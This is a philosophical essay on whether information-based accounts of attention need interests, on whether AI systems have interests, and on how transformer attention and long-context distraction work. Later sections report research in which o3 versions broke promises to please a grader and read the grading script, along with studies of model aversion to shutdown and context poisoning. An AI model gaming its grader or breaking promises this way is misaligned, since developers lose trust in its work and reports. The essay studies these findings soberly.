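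In engineering, the people who build or use a system decide which information is relevant. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an overview of how robots and other artificial agents exchange messages, treats a message as good if it lets the receiver achieve its goal, even if the receiver couldn't reconstruct everything the sender knew. The overview presents the information bottleneck as one way to produce such messages.

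*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) brings relevance closer to the value of information by defining it in terms of action instead of prediction. It proposes that a system should keep the distinctions that affect which action is adequate, given the consequences. Suppose the hotel guest's channel could distinguish a fire in the kitchen from one in the laundry. If Y were the location of the fire, the information bottleneck would favor keeping that distinction. The new criterion would drop it if she should leave by the same stairs in either case, but keep it if the kitchen were next to the stairs. This captures what made the fire channel valuable, but someone must also specify what the consequences are worth.

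Any system that receives signals has future input, which could perhaps serve as Y without anyone choosing one. But a system that selected one channel purely for how well it predicted that input would choose the wallpaper again. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) applies the method to optimal prediction, and a brain that kept whatever helped it predict what it would sense next would apparently need no interests. Hotel wallpaper rarely changes from one day to the next, however, so the pattern provides almost 3 bits about tomorrow's view of the wall. The fire channel can provide at most 0.34 bits about the future, because no signal carries more information about anything else than its own entropy.

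A more promising answer comes from the speech example. Tishby and colleagues observe that which features of speech are relevant to a listener depends on the structure of her auditory system and the sounds she heard early in life. Evolution and learning settled those features without anyone choosing them, and both are also sources of function. Before accepting that answer, though, we should examine the claim that there is no full information without interests.

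### Difference plus meaning

In her interview with Brain Inspired, Jennings argues that information in the ordinary sense is difference plus meaning, and that attention supplies both. Separating a foreground from a background creates a difference, like that between a zero and a one, which is enough for Shannon information. Attention also supplies meaning because it makes this separation according to what is valuable to the subject. Research on information systems contains a similar idea. Mingers (2013) reports that Checkland described information in 1990 as "data plus meaning", with the meaning coming from the observer.

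Jennings (2020), in *Attention, Perception, and Knowledge*, applies to perception a common view in biology, that information exists only for something that consumes it. On her account, raw sensations inform a subject only once attention organises them according to the subject's interests. Her evidence is that conscious perception always seems to have a foreground and a background.

If she is right, an information account that uses "information" in this full sense depends on an interests account. Attention also can't consist in selecting full information that already exists, because on her view attention produces it. A defender of the information account would have to say that attention selects something less than full information, such as natural information, and that the subject's interests then give it meaning.

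The interviewer suggested that this is circular, since a person would already need meaning in order to look for it. Jennings replied that we already have it. Someone who sees a tree and asks what it means to her is connecting it with interests she had before. This avoids the circle, but the interests themselves may require information. If an interest is a tendency to seek something out, a baby with an interest in faces must be able to tell faces from other things, so she needs some information about faces before she can have the interest. Natural information could meet this need, perhaps together with a function inherited from evolution. If so, interests depend on one kind of information, even if another kind depends on interests.

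"Meaning" is also ambiguous here. A tourist without a car can understand a no-parking sign perfectly, but it means nothing to her because nothing she cares about depends on it. The sign has *content* for her but no *significance*. Jennings's question about what a tree means to someone concerns its significance, which does seem to need interests. Her argument is weaker for content. The hotel guest can understand that next door's wallpaper has green stripes without caring about it. Jennings could reply that the guest learned to recognise stripes, and the tourist learned to read, because they once had interests that these skills served. That may well be true, but it would explain how they acquired the skills, not what they are doing when they use them.

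### Functions in place of interests

Dretske, Millikan and Shea would deny that content needs interests even in the background. On their view, the blue patch means water because of its job. The same idea could explain relevance. Suppose the figures of 100 and 10 measure lost descendants instead of anything the guest minds. Animals that ignored smoke would have left fewer offspring, so natural selection would have favoured brains in which the smell of smoke takes priority over the sight of a pattern. Selection would in effect have fixed Y, and we could explain why the guest turns towards the smoke without referring to what she wants.

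A state's function can conflict with the interests of the creature that has it. Evolution has given Pacific salmon the drive to swim upstream and spawn, after which they die. The drive performs its function even though it doesn't benefit the salmon. A state can therefore have a function, and so a content, without serving any of the creature's interests.

Santa Fe Institute's *The Meaning of Information* describes an example from the biologist David Haig, in which a simple device strikes a spark. The spark does nothing in oxygen alone, but it causes an explosion if hydrogen is also present. Haig then adds a hydrogen sensor, so that the device sparks when it detects no hydrogen. If the device does nothing when it detects hydrogen, the sensor's signal makes a difference to what happens. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who has worked with Haig on what meaning is, borrows the phrase "a difference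 that makes a difference" for this in an Edge piece of that title.

If an engineer fitted the sensor to prevent explosions, a function theory implies that its signal means hydrogen, and that the signal is false when something else sets it off. The device has no evident interest in staying in one piece, but the engineer had an interest in preventing explosions, and without it the sensor would have no such function. Functions that come from design therefore involve interests, but not the device's own. This still counts against Jennings, who requires meaning to come from the interests of the subject that has the information.

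Functions also depend on history, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Cao raises this objection to Millikan's and Dretske's theories with the thought experiment of Swampman, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of a living man. The copy has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on these theories his brain states have no functions and no content. Yet he would run from a burning building just as the original would, and it's natural to say that he noticed the smoke. Jennings's account can handle this case more easily, at least for interests, because Swampman has tendencies to seek things out and respond to them from the moment he appears. Shea's theory might let him acquire functions before long, since he would soon start learning and keeping himself alive, but his first smell of smoke would still have no content.

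*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky, 2018) defines semantic information as the information a physical system has about its surroundings that is causally necessary for it to go on existing. This definition requires neither interests nor a history of selection. To apply it, we scramble the correlation between the system and its surroundings and see whether the system becomes less likely to survive. Scrambling the connection between fires and the guest's smoke alarm would lower her chances of survival, but scrambling the connection between the wallpaper and what she is told about it would not. So only the information about fires counts as semantic, and the same would be true for Swampman.

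A definition of semantic information based on survival does less well with other things that people attend to. A woman waiting for news of her brother's operation may be in no danger herself. She would live just as long if the message were scrambled, so the definition gives it little or no semantic information, yet the news matters to her more than almost anything. The definition also comes close to bringing back interests in another form, since staying alive is the most basic interest most creatures have.

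The news from the hospital is also a problem for function theories, though a smaller one, because evolution could have given people a mechanism for keeping track of relatives. But suppose the hotel guest is a restorer who decided this morning to find a particular wallpaper pattern for a client. The pattern next door is now worth knowing about, yet evolution didn't select for an interest in wallpaper, and she has had no time to learn from feedback that this pattern is useful. The best reply uses Millikan's example of the chameleon, which Johnson applies to attention. The function of a chameleon's skin is to match whatever is underneath it, and the guest's attention could similarly have the function of giving priority to whatever serves her current needs or goals. This explains how something with no evolutionary history can become relevant, but only by referring to her goals, so we can't say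 what her attention ought to select without knowing them.

A defender of the information account can still treat her goal as an input. It sets Y for the day, and attention is the selection that follows. Nothing in the mathematics requires Y to come from the system that uses it. A client could set it, or a programmer could. (With a language model, Y can't simply be read off the training, because, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out, the objective that shaped a system isn't a full description of what it does. Whether a training objective could give the system interests is a further question.)

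How much this concedes to Jennings depends on what she requires of an interest. She traces a person's first interests to evolution and early upbringing, which are also sources of function. A bee's tendency to seek nectar seems to fit her definition of an interest, and it also has a function. If interests are no more than such tendencies, an information account can easily admit them, since any system that selects flexibly will probably have some. It would be a much larger concession to say that the bee must have a stake in finding nectar, or that its interests taken together must give nectar priority over other things. Neither is needed for the dance to mean nectar or for other bees to follow it to the right field.

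## What an interest is, and whether AI systems have any

Having an interest in something can mean seeking it out or being worse off without it. A bee seeks out nectar and starves without it, so it rarely matters which meaning we use for bees. But a language-model agent may seek something out without being worse off if it doesn't get it. The clinic's agent seeks out messages about chest pain, yet it is hard to say what it would lose by missing one.

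### Chocolate and vaccinations

Philosophers of animal ethics separated these senses because they wanted to know which beings can have rights. Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), distinguished what an individual is interested in from what is in its interest. A dog may be interested in chocolate, which can poison it. Vaccination is in the dog's interest, even if the dog would rather avoid it.

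Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that interests are made up of desires and aims, which require some kind of awareness. On this view a car has no good of its own, however much its owner values it, and neither does a tree, even though it needs water and light. Other philosophers think a tree can do well or badly without wanting anything.

If Feinberg is right, whether a machine has a stake depends on whether it has desires, but if his opponents are right, the machine would need something like a life.

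### A thermostat, a plant, a chess program and a dog

Decision theorists use a weaker notion than either of these. For them, an agent has preferences if it can compare any two options and, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If the list of options is finite, we can then give each one a number, its utility, such that the agent prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y). A program that always picks whichever word comes first in the dictionary meets these conditions, so consistent preferences don't show that anything matters to the system that has them.

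A biological need is a condition a living thing must meet to stay alive and healthy. A derived interest is someone else's interest that a system serves. When a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, for example, the preference for 20°C belongs to the householder. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) draws a parallel distinction for meaning. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake.

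| | Takes an interest | Has preferences | Has biological needs | Has a stake | Serves derived interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | barely | trivially | no | no | yes |
| Plant | barely | trivially | yes | disputed | sometimes |
| Chess program | yes, in winning | yes | no | disputed | yes |
| Dog | yes | yes | yes | yes | sometimes |

A thermostat responds only to temperature, in one way, and never looks for anything. A seedling does a little more because it grows towards the light, but the main reason to think it has interests is that it can wither. A guide dog serves its owner's interests and also has its own.

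The chess program is the most instructive of the four. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, uses the example of AlphaZero, which learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, without human games to copy. It steers towards a win from positions nobody has seen before, which makes it far more flexible than a seedling. But nothing seems to get worse for it when it loses, unless having the goal of winning is enough to make losing bad for it. The clinic's agent is similar, except that someone gives it a new goal in words for each job.

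### The bacterium and the candle

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) makes the most detailed case that language models have no interests of their own. It starts with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Through its metabolism, the bacterium makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It would fall apart if it stopped, so some chemicals are good for it and others are bad, without anybody deciding which. It swims towards the good ones.

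They draw three conditions for agency from such cases:

- *Individuality*: the system produces or at least sustains itself.
- *Normativity*: the system's own upkeep determines what counts as good or bad for it.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system, not its surroundings, is the source of what it does.

A language model fails the test of individuality because people build it and keep it running. It fails the test of normativity because it won't fall apart if it answers badly, and because its engineers set the standard that shaped it. It also mostly reacts to prompts. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that tools, memory and loops bring agents closer to interactional asymmetry, since an agent's own output then becomes part of what it responds to.

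Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's supporting evidence is out of date. They observe that ChatGPT doesn't realise it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but coding agents now run tests on their own work and fix what fails. They could fairly reply that an agent can follow a checking procedure without caring about the result, but then their argument has to rest on self-maintenance alone.

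Self-maintenance doesn't seem to be enough to give something a stake in its own survival. A candle flame keeps itself burning by melting the wax that feeds it, but few people think that running out of wax is bad for the flame. The bacterium is more like an agent because it adjusts its behaviour to stay alive, but it is less obvious why that should make survival good for it.

Having a stake also doesn't require meeting all three conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a hospital patient isn't acting when a nurse looks after them, even though the nurse's work serves the patient's own norms. The patient still has an enormous stake in that work, so a system could have a stake without meeting the condition of interactional asymmetry.

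Their account also allows for norms that go beyond biology. A person's habits can form a network that sustains itself. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher tries to write good philosophy, and doing so keeps her a philosopher. If such a network is a source of norms, a machine might have norms without having a metabolism. An ordinary language model has no such network, because using it after training doesn't change its weights. An agent with a lasting memory, whose habits survived only because it kept exercising them, would be a harder case.

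Montemayor's *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reaches a similar verdict from a broader notion of need, which covers emotional and intellectual needs as well as biological ones. Montemayor defines attention as keeping track of information relevant to an agent's needs, so needs are central for him, as they are for Johnson. A machine might match or exceed human results without any motivation, or it might do the same tasks because it was motivated to satisfy its own needs. He suggests that all existing AI is at best of the unmotivated kind. Part of his reason is that people decide which problems are worth their time, while AI systems mostly solve the problems people give them.

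Two systems with the same success rate could differ in this way, so measuring performance won't tell us which kind we have. We therefore need other evidence of motivation, such as what a system does when it has a choice of tasks. Montemayor doesn't require a body or conscious experience for this kind of intelligence, and he leaves open that a future machine could have it.

### Desires that arrive in a prompt

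People who think AI agents have interests usually start with desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider two theories of desire. According to one, *interpretationism*, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, provided the behaviour is complex enough. A coding agent, for example, breaks a job into parts, edits several files, runs the tests and tries something else when they fail. The natural explanation is that it wants the tests to pass and believes the bug is in a certain file.

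According to *representationalism*, a desire must be an internal state that represents an outcome and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent things. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then tell from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Representing the board isn't the same as desiring to win, though, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have desires.

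They list several complications for agents: users set the goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training leaves a mix of tendencies with no clear order of priority. Chai and Railton note that the lack of memory is becoming less of a problem, since most modern agents have some form of it.

The objection that users set the goals is also weaker than it looks, because people get desires from parents, employers and advertisers, and a desire can be a person's own even if somebody else put it there. The clerk who adds up bills differs from the clinic's agent because he has many other desires, and he can weigh the instruction against them and resign. Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin makes a similar distinction. He counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for what they help to achieve, but he thinks it has desires only if it also uses its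 goals in practical reasoning and acquires a coherent set of them through learning. Most language-model agents meet the standard for agency but not the one for desires.

On a desire theory of wellbeing, which philosophers such as Chris Heathwood defend, someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If the clinic's agent did want urgent messages to come first, burying one would be bad for the agent as well as for the patient. The agent would have an interest without having a body, and perhaps without having any feelings. Goldstein and Levinstein mention this theory but allow that harm may require more, such as consciousness.

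In 1984, Derek Parfit described a difficulty for desire theories. Someone meets a stranger on a train, learns that he is ill and hopes he will recover. He recovers years later, but she never hears about it. She gets what she wanted, but she doesn't seem any better off. One common response is to count only desires about a person's own life. This would exclude the desire of the clinic's agent, since it is about a patient the agent will never hear from again.

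Chai and Railton approach the question through agency, which they divide into seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva has some of these to a small degree, because it can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef. AI agents have much more. Chai and Railton say that these agents can suffer setbacks and make gains in pursuing their goals, and that they share with people a basic concern for the freedom, security and resources that pursuing goals requires. They add that the law can already benefit or harm corporations, which have no unified mind.

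This shows that AI agents can have instrumental interests, but an instrumental interest is the agent's own only to the extent that the goal behind it is. A courier who needs petrol to deliver a parcel no longer needs it for that purpose if the customer cancels. Likewise, the clinic's agent needs access to the inbox only for as long as the clinic wants its messages sorted. Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the goals, and that chatbots have no unified self, consciousness or emotion. Their comparison with corporations gives little support either, because bankruptcy harms the staff and shareholders, and it is unclear whether it also harms the company itself.

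### What models choose to do

Until recently, most research on AI preferences consisted of asking models what they would prefer. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models from 10 providers choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 10 or 20 temperature conversions. Some tasks were tedious, and others, such as writing crossword clues, were creative. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output. The difference was larger in more capable models.

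In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues scored the results on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of d points gives a probability of winning of:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The gap between the most and least popular types of question was typically over 600 points, so the most popular type would win about 97% of comparisons between the two. Models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. These scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar questions, and would win only about one in seven comparisons against them. Obscene questions scored even lower.

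The most popular questions were what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. They let models write about any topic, then composed questions that would elicit similar writing. A model may choose such a question because it already tends to write that kind of essay, so the choice may not reflect the enjoyment that the name suggests.

More capable models also had more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues measured coherence by how often preferences among three options formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. (Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.) Several models also had a strong bias towards the option in a particular position, either first or second. Wang and colleagues removed this bias statistically.

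These results are good evidence of preferences in the decision-theoretic sense. They are also some evidence that models take an interest in certain tasks, although the models chose from options the experimenters offered and didn't have to seek anything out. They don't bear on whether the models have a stake. Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose, partly to avoid the question of whether AI systems feel anything.

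An earlier study, *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), came closer to putting something at stake for the models by using outcomes that could be bad for them. It gave eight models scenarios involving shutdown, deletion, restrictions on their abilities and similar outcomes, and varied the severity of each. A model that cared about avoiding deletion should give up more to avoid a higher risk of it. Only five of the 48 combinations of model and scenario type showed a coherent pattern of this kind, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

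That counts against the idea that these models had a settled aversion to shutdown. Shutdown could still be bad for them, just as a baby can have a stake in being vaccinated while being indifferent to it. Even a clear aversion wouldn't have shown that the models had a stake in shutdown, since a model could learn to avoid it from stories about robots.

### Changing the order of the options

Many of the preferences researchers find in models depend on how they ask. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles four models endorsed with the models' decisions in particular cases, and found that a small change in prompt format could often reverse a choice. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews evidence that questionnaire answers also change with the language of the prompt and the order of the questions.

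*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Thirty models chose between a short-term and a long-term option, then chose again with the order swapped. For periods of one to five years, models in several families changed their answer more than half the time. A model that does this is responding to the order of the options and has no preference between them.

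People are sensitive to wording too. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that many people reversed their choice between two public health programmes when the description changed from lives saved to deaths. This doesn't show that they had no interest in saving lives. A choice that changes with the order of the options is stronger evidence against an interest, because the description of each option stays the same. A dog that prefers meat to celery will choose the meat whichever side it is on.

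Researchers disagree about whether incoherence goes away as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025, from forced choices among 500 described outcomes, that coherent values emerge as models become more capable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* points out that they treated the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found significant incoherence even in the most capable models and no sign that greater capability removes it, though models were less incoherent when they had time to reason. This need not contradict Wang and colleagues, whose measure detects circular preferences within a fixed set of tasks. A model could avoid circular preferences and still change its preferences when someone alters the details of a case.

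Goldstein and Levinstein, who regard instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have minds, suggest two replies. The first is that each session produces a separate agent with its own desires, so the agent playing chess has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. This seems reasonable when the tasks differ that much. But if swapping two options also produces a new agent, the reply can explain away any inconsistency, and the desires are too short-lived to explain much. The second reply, which researchers can test, is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the changing behaviour.

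### Promises and graders

During reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores what a model produces. The model could learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it thinks the grader will reward. The two lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed.

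Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained one on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't just imitate what they had read. Both copies then worked on a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

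| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where later versions also sided with the grader more strongly. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues had trained other models to please the grader, the users or the leadership. In tests on short programs, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

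This is better evidence of a goal than most of the preference studies provide. What the late version believed the grader wanted explains why it kept its promises in one condition and broke them in the other, so the difference need not be a sign of instability. The behavior also fits Jennings's definition of an interest as a tendency to seek something out and respond to it. On some of the tests, versions of o3 searched for the grading script and read it in up to a third of attempts. So it is fair to say they took an interest in the grader's verdict, at least on tasks like these. Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another.

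The experiment doesn't show that a good grade made anything better for the model. Højmark and colleagues distinguish seeking reward for its own sake from seeking it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification, but their measure doesn't separate the two. Similarly, a student's revision looks the same whether she wants good marks for their own sake or for a scholarship. Even if the model sought reward for its own sake, getting it would benefit the model only if something like a desire theory of wellbeing is true.

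### Why a loss function isn't yet an interest

Models are trained to achieve a low loss or a high reward, but this doesn't show that a trained model has an interest in achieving either. A loss function is a formula in the program that trains the model. For next-word prediction, the loss on each word can be written as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the text reads "Elephants don't play chess" and the model gives "chess" a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make "chess" more likely, and when the probability reaches 1/4, the loss is 2 bits. After training, an engineer could delete the formula without changing the model's behavior.

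The word "reward" is misleading for the same reason. A dog trainer can use biscuits as rewards because the dog already wants them. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training program uses to make some outputs more likely and others less likely, and this works whether or not the model wants anything.

A model can also do well on its training objective while acquiring a different goal. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that earned rewards for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right, where the coin had usually been. Similarly, natural selection has favoured reed warblers that raise their own chicks, but the birds are disposed to put food into open beaks in their nests, including the beaks of cuckoos.

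Millière and Buckner warn against inferring what a system does from its training objective, and their warning applies to interests too. Even if we know that a model was trained to predict words, please its users or get high grades, we can't conclude that it wants to.

A training objective could become something the model takes an interest in, but the model would have to represent what the objective rewards and act on that representation, so that it would act differently if it came to believe that something else earned the reward. The late version of o3 seems to have met this condition on the tasks in the experiment. There is also evidence from inside Claude Fable 5, a more recent model. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers found a representation of the grader in it, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned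 in training. For the goal to count as a desire by Butlin's standard, the model would also have to weigh it against other goals.

A stake would require something more. On a desire theory, a desire of the right kind might be enough. For Barandiaran and Almendros, how well the model represented its grader wouldn't matter unless high grades helped it to sustain itself. Training somewhat resembles this, because developers keep the versions that score well and discard the rest. But manufacturers also keep the car designs that sell well, and nobody thinks that this gives a car a stake in its sales.

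## What language models and their agents do when they are said to attend

When engineers say that a language model attends, they mean that it performs a certain calculation internally, whether or not it wants anything. Psychologists who test language models mean something the whole model does, such as naming the colour of a word instead of reading it aloud. An agent built on the model also has to choose which files and messages to open. A system can do one of these things well and another badly.

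### Inside an attention head

Engineers' use of the word "attention" comes from machine translation. Sawant and Singh (2020) explain in *Understanding Attention* that earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers, so they did worse as sentences got longer. In 2015 Bahdanau and colleagues had the network take a new weighted average of the whole source sentence for each word it produced. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, do this within a single text. They break the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and update each token's representation by averaging in information from others. The unit that does the averaging is called an *attention head*.

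Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, give the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For every token, the head computes three lists of numbers:

- a *query*, which the head compares with the keys of other tokens;
- a *key*, which it compares with their queries;
- a *value*, which is what the token contributes to the average.

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the number of entries in each query and key. To score a pair of tokens, the head multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by √d. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1.

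Suppose d is 4 and a head is updating "barked" in "The dog barked". The query for "barked" gives a total of 4 with the key for "dog", 2 with the key for "barked" and 0 with the key for "The". Dividing these totals by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| barked | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| the | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

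The output, (0.67, 0.24), is the weighted average of the values. It comes mostly from "dog", which could help later layers represent what barked. Real values have many more entries, and a large model runs many heads side by side in each layer.

This calculation doesn't reduce the work, because the head scores "the" in the same way as "dog" and gives it a low weight only after the comparison. If each token is compared with itself and every token before it, 1,000 tokens make 500,500 pairs, and 2,000 tokens make about four times as many. In Broadbent's model, selection protects a system that can't process everything, whereas standard transformer attention processes every token and accounts for a large part of the computation. Zhao and colleagues therefore regard it as a way of extracting relationships from data, not as a solution to a processing limit. It has more in common with biased competition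 than with Broadbent's model, since the weights sum to 1 and one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

Zhao and colleagues also contrast people, who direct their attention by their goals, with transformers, whose attention weights depend only on training and input. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the input includes the user's instructions. "List the dates" and "list the names" produce different queries later in the text, so the same document gets different weights. The instruction therefore affects the weights partly as a goal directs a person's attention, whether that goal is the user's or the model's.

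### Weight and relevance

Heads often give a lot of weight to tokens with hardly any content, especially at the very beginning of a text, so a large weight doesn't always mean that the token is relevant. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named these low-content tokens *attention sinks*. One explanation is that the weights have to sum to 1, so a head has to assign weight to some token even when nothing in the text matches the query.

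In the example above, if the score for "the" rose from 0 to 4, its weight would be 0.84, leaving 0.11 for "dog" and 0.04 for "barked". Because the value of "the" is (0, 0), it would contribute nothing to the output, and its larger weight would only shrink the output to (0.11, 0.04). Someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that the model was concentrating on "the".

In some heads, though, weight is a good guide to relevance. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) draws on earlier research into "retrieval heads", where more weight on the passage containing an answer goes with a higher chance of a correct answer. So a weight can be evidence of relevance, but only for someone who already knows what the head does and what the token's value contributes.

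### Models that name what they will read

Engineers have also built sparse forms of attention, which reduce computation by leaving out some comparisons. Some layers cover only recent tokens. Other designs scan the text quickly for promising tokens and apply full attention only to those. This is closer to a bottleneck, although the scan still takes longer as the text grows.

In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) removed the scan by having the model write down which parts of the text it would attend to. They split a long text into numbered segments of about 2,000 tokens. As it reasons in writing, the model can open the whole text, open particular segments, or work only from what it has already written, and the software blocks the rest. To find how long a company took to go public, a model might open the whole text, then only segments 2 and 7,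 which give the founding (2003) and the listing (2011), and then subtract with every segment closed.

Ho and colleagues tried this on 15 sources of long-text questions. Gemma-4-31B read 46% fewer tokens per answer, and its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.1%. Qwen-3.6-27B read 20% fewer, and its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.8%, though the reduction in tokens varied between 6% and 31% from run to run. Neither model had special training for the task, so both could already identify fairly well where the relevant text was. They separately analyse six other sources on which the method lost accuracy or read more.

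In this system, words the model writes determine which segments are open to the heads that would otherwise read the whole text. A standard head reads an irrelevant page and gives it a low weight, but these heads don't read a page at all while its segment is closed. The page can still influence the model indirectly, for example through what the model wrote while the segment was open.

### One fact in a long document

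Tests on long inputs measure how well a whole model keeps to what its task requires. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the database company Chroma, found that 18 models became less reliable as their inputs got longer, even on simple tasks. Some newer models are less affected. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning about networks of connected items, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% on inputs of 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The kind of irrelevant text around the network made little difference to either model's score.

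According to Arjmandi's *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), many earlier experiments on text length were flawed. To test whether models do better with shorter texts, researchers cut out the middle, which often removed the answer. Arjmandi used a test that scatters simple facts, such as who went to the kitchen, through passages from books. He shortened the texts to a quarter of their length by cutting either the middle or only the filler.

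| Model | Correct with the full text | After cutting the middle | After cutting only filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 28% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 31% | 95% |

Removing the filler helped the two weaker models and made almost no difference to the two stronger ones. The filler therefore doesn't explain why Opus got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

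Misleading text lowers a model's accuracy more than filler does. Gao and colleagues gave models one passage that answered a question, surrounded by other passages. These were either filler or misleading passages from Wikipedia, which were on the right subject but didn't contain the answer. In texts of 128,000 tokens, accuracy dropped steeply when a tenth of the surrounding passages were misleading, and only a little further as the proportion rose to all of them. On one set of questions, the first tenth caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in accuracy.

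The softmax formula helps to explain this. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with scores of 9 for the passage with the answer, 8 for a misleading passage and 1 for filler. Treating each passage as if it were a single token, the share of weight that goes to the answer is:

e⁹ / (e⁹ + m·e⁸ + f·e¹)

Here m is the number of misleading passages and f is the number of filler passages. With 100 filler passages, the answer gets 97% of the weight. Replacing ten of them with misleading passages reduces its share to 21%, and replacing the other ninety reduces it to 3%. The first ten misleading passages cause most of the loss, so removing half of the misleading passages helps very little when there are many.

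The experiment used three open models, the newest from 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. The formula also describes one averaged head, but a model has many heads and can reason about a passage after reading it.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports an even starker result. A model had to find a numeric code in a text. Other codes with different labels, such as "backup code", did not lower its accuracy. But adding one sentence identical to the right one except for its number cut accuracy by about a third, and adding two cut it by about two thirds. This result is harder to interpret, because if nothing else in the text marked the right sentence, a person would have had to guess too.

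Distractibility also depends on training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, states that the model scored 30–40% lower on factual questions when it was given documents that didn't contain the answers than when it answered from memory alone. After the developers trained it on questions with irrelevant documents attached, the loss was 10%.

### Naming the ink

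In the Stroop task, which psychologists have used since the 1930s, people see colour words printed in coloured ink and name the colour of the ink. "Blue" in red ink is harder than "blue" in blue ink because reading is automatic and they have to hold back the word. Language models are in a similar position, since they have had far more training in reading words than in naming colours.

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Stroop test, in which the task is to name the ink color of words that themselves name colors. *AI fails classic attention test*, in PNAS Nexus, reports that GPT-4o named 91% of mismatched inks correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude was 76% correct at twenty words, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, and 24% correct at forty. People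 stay about 95% correct even in very long tests.

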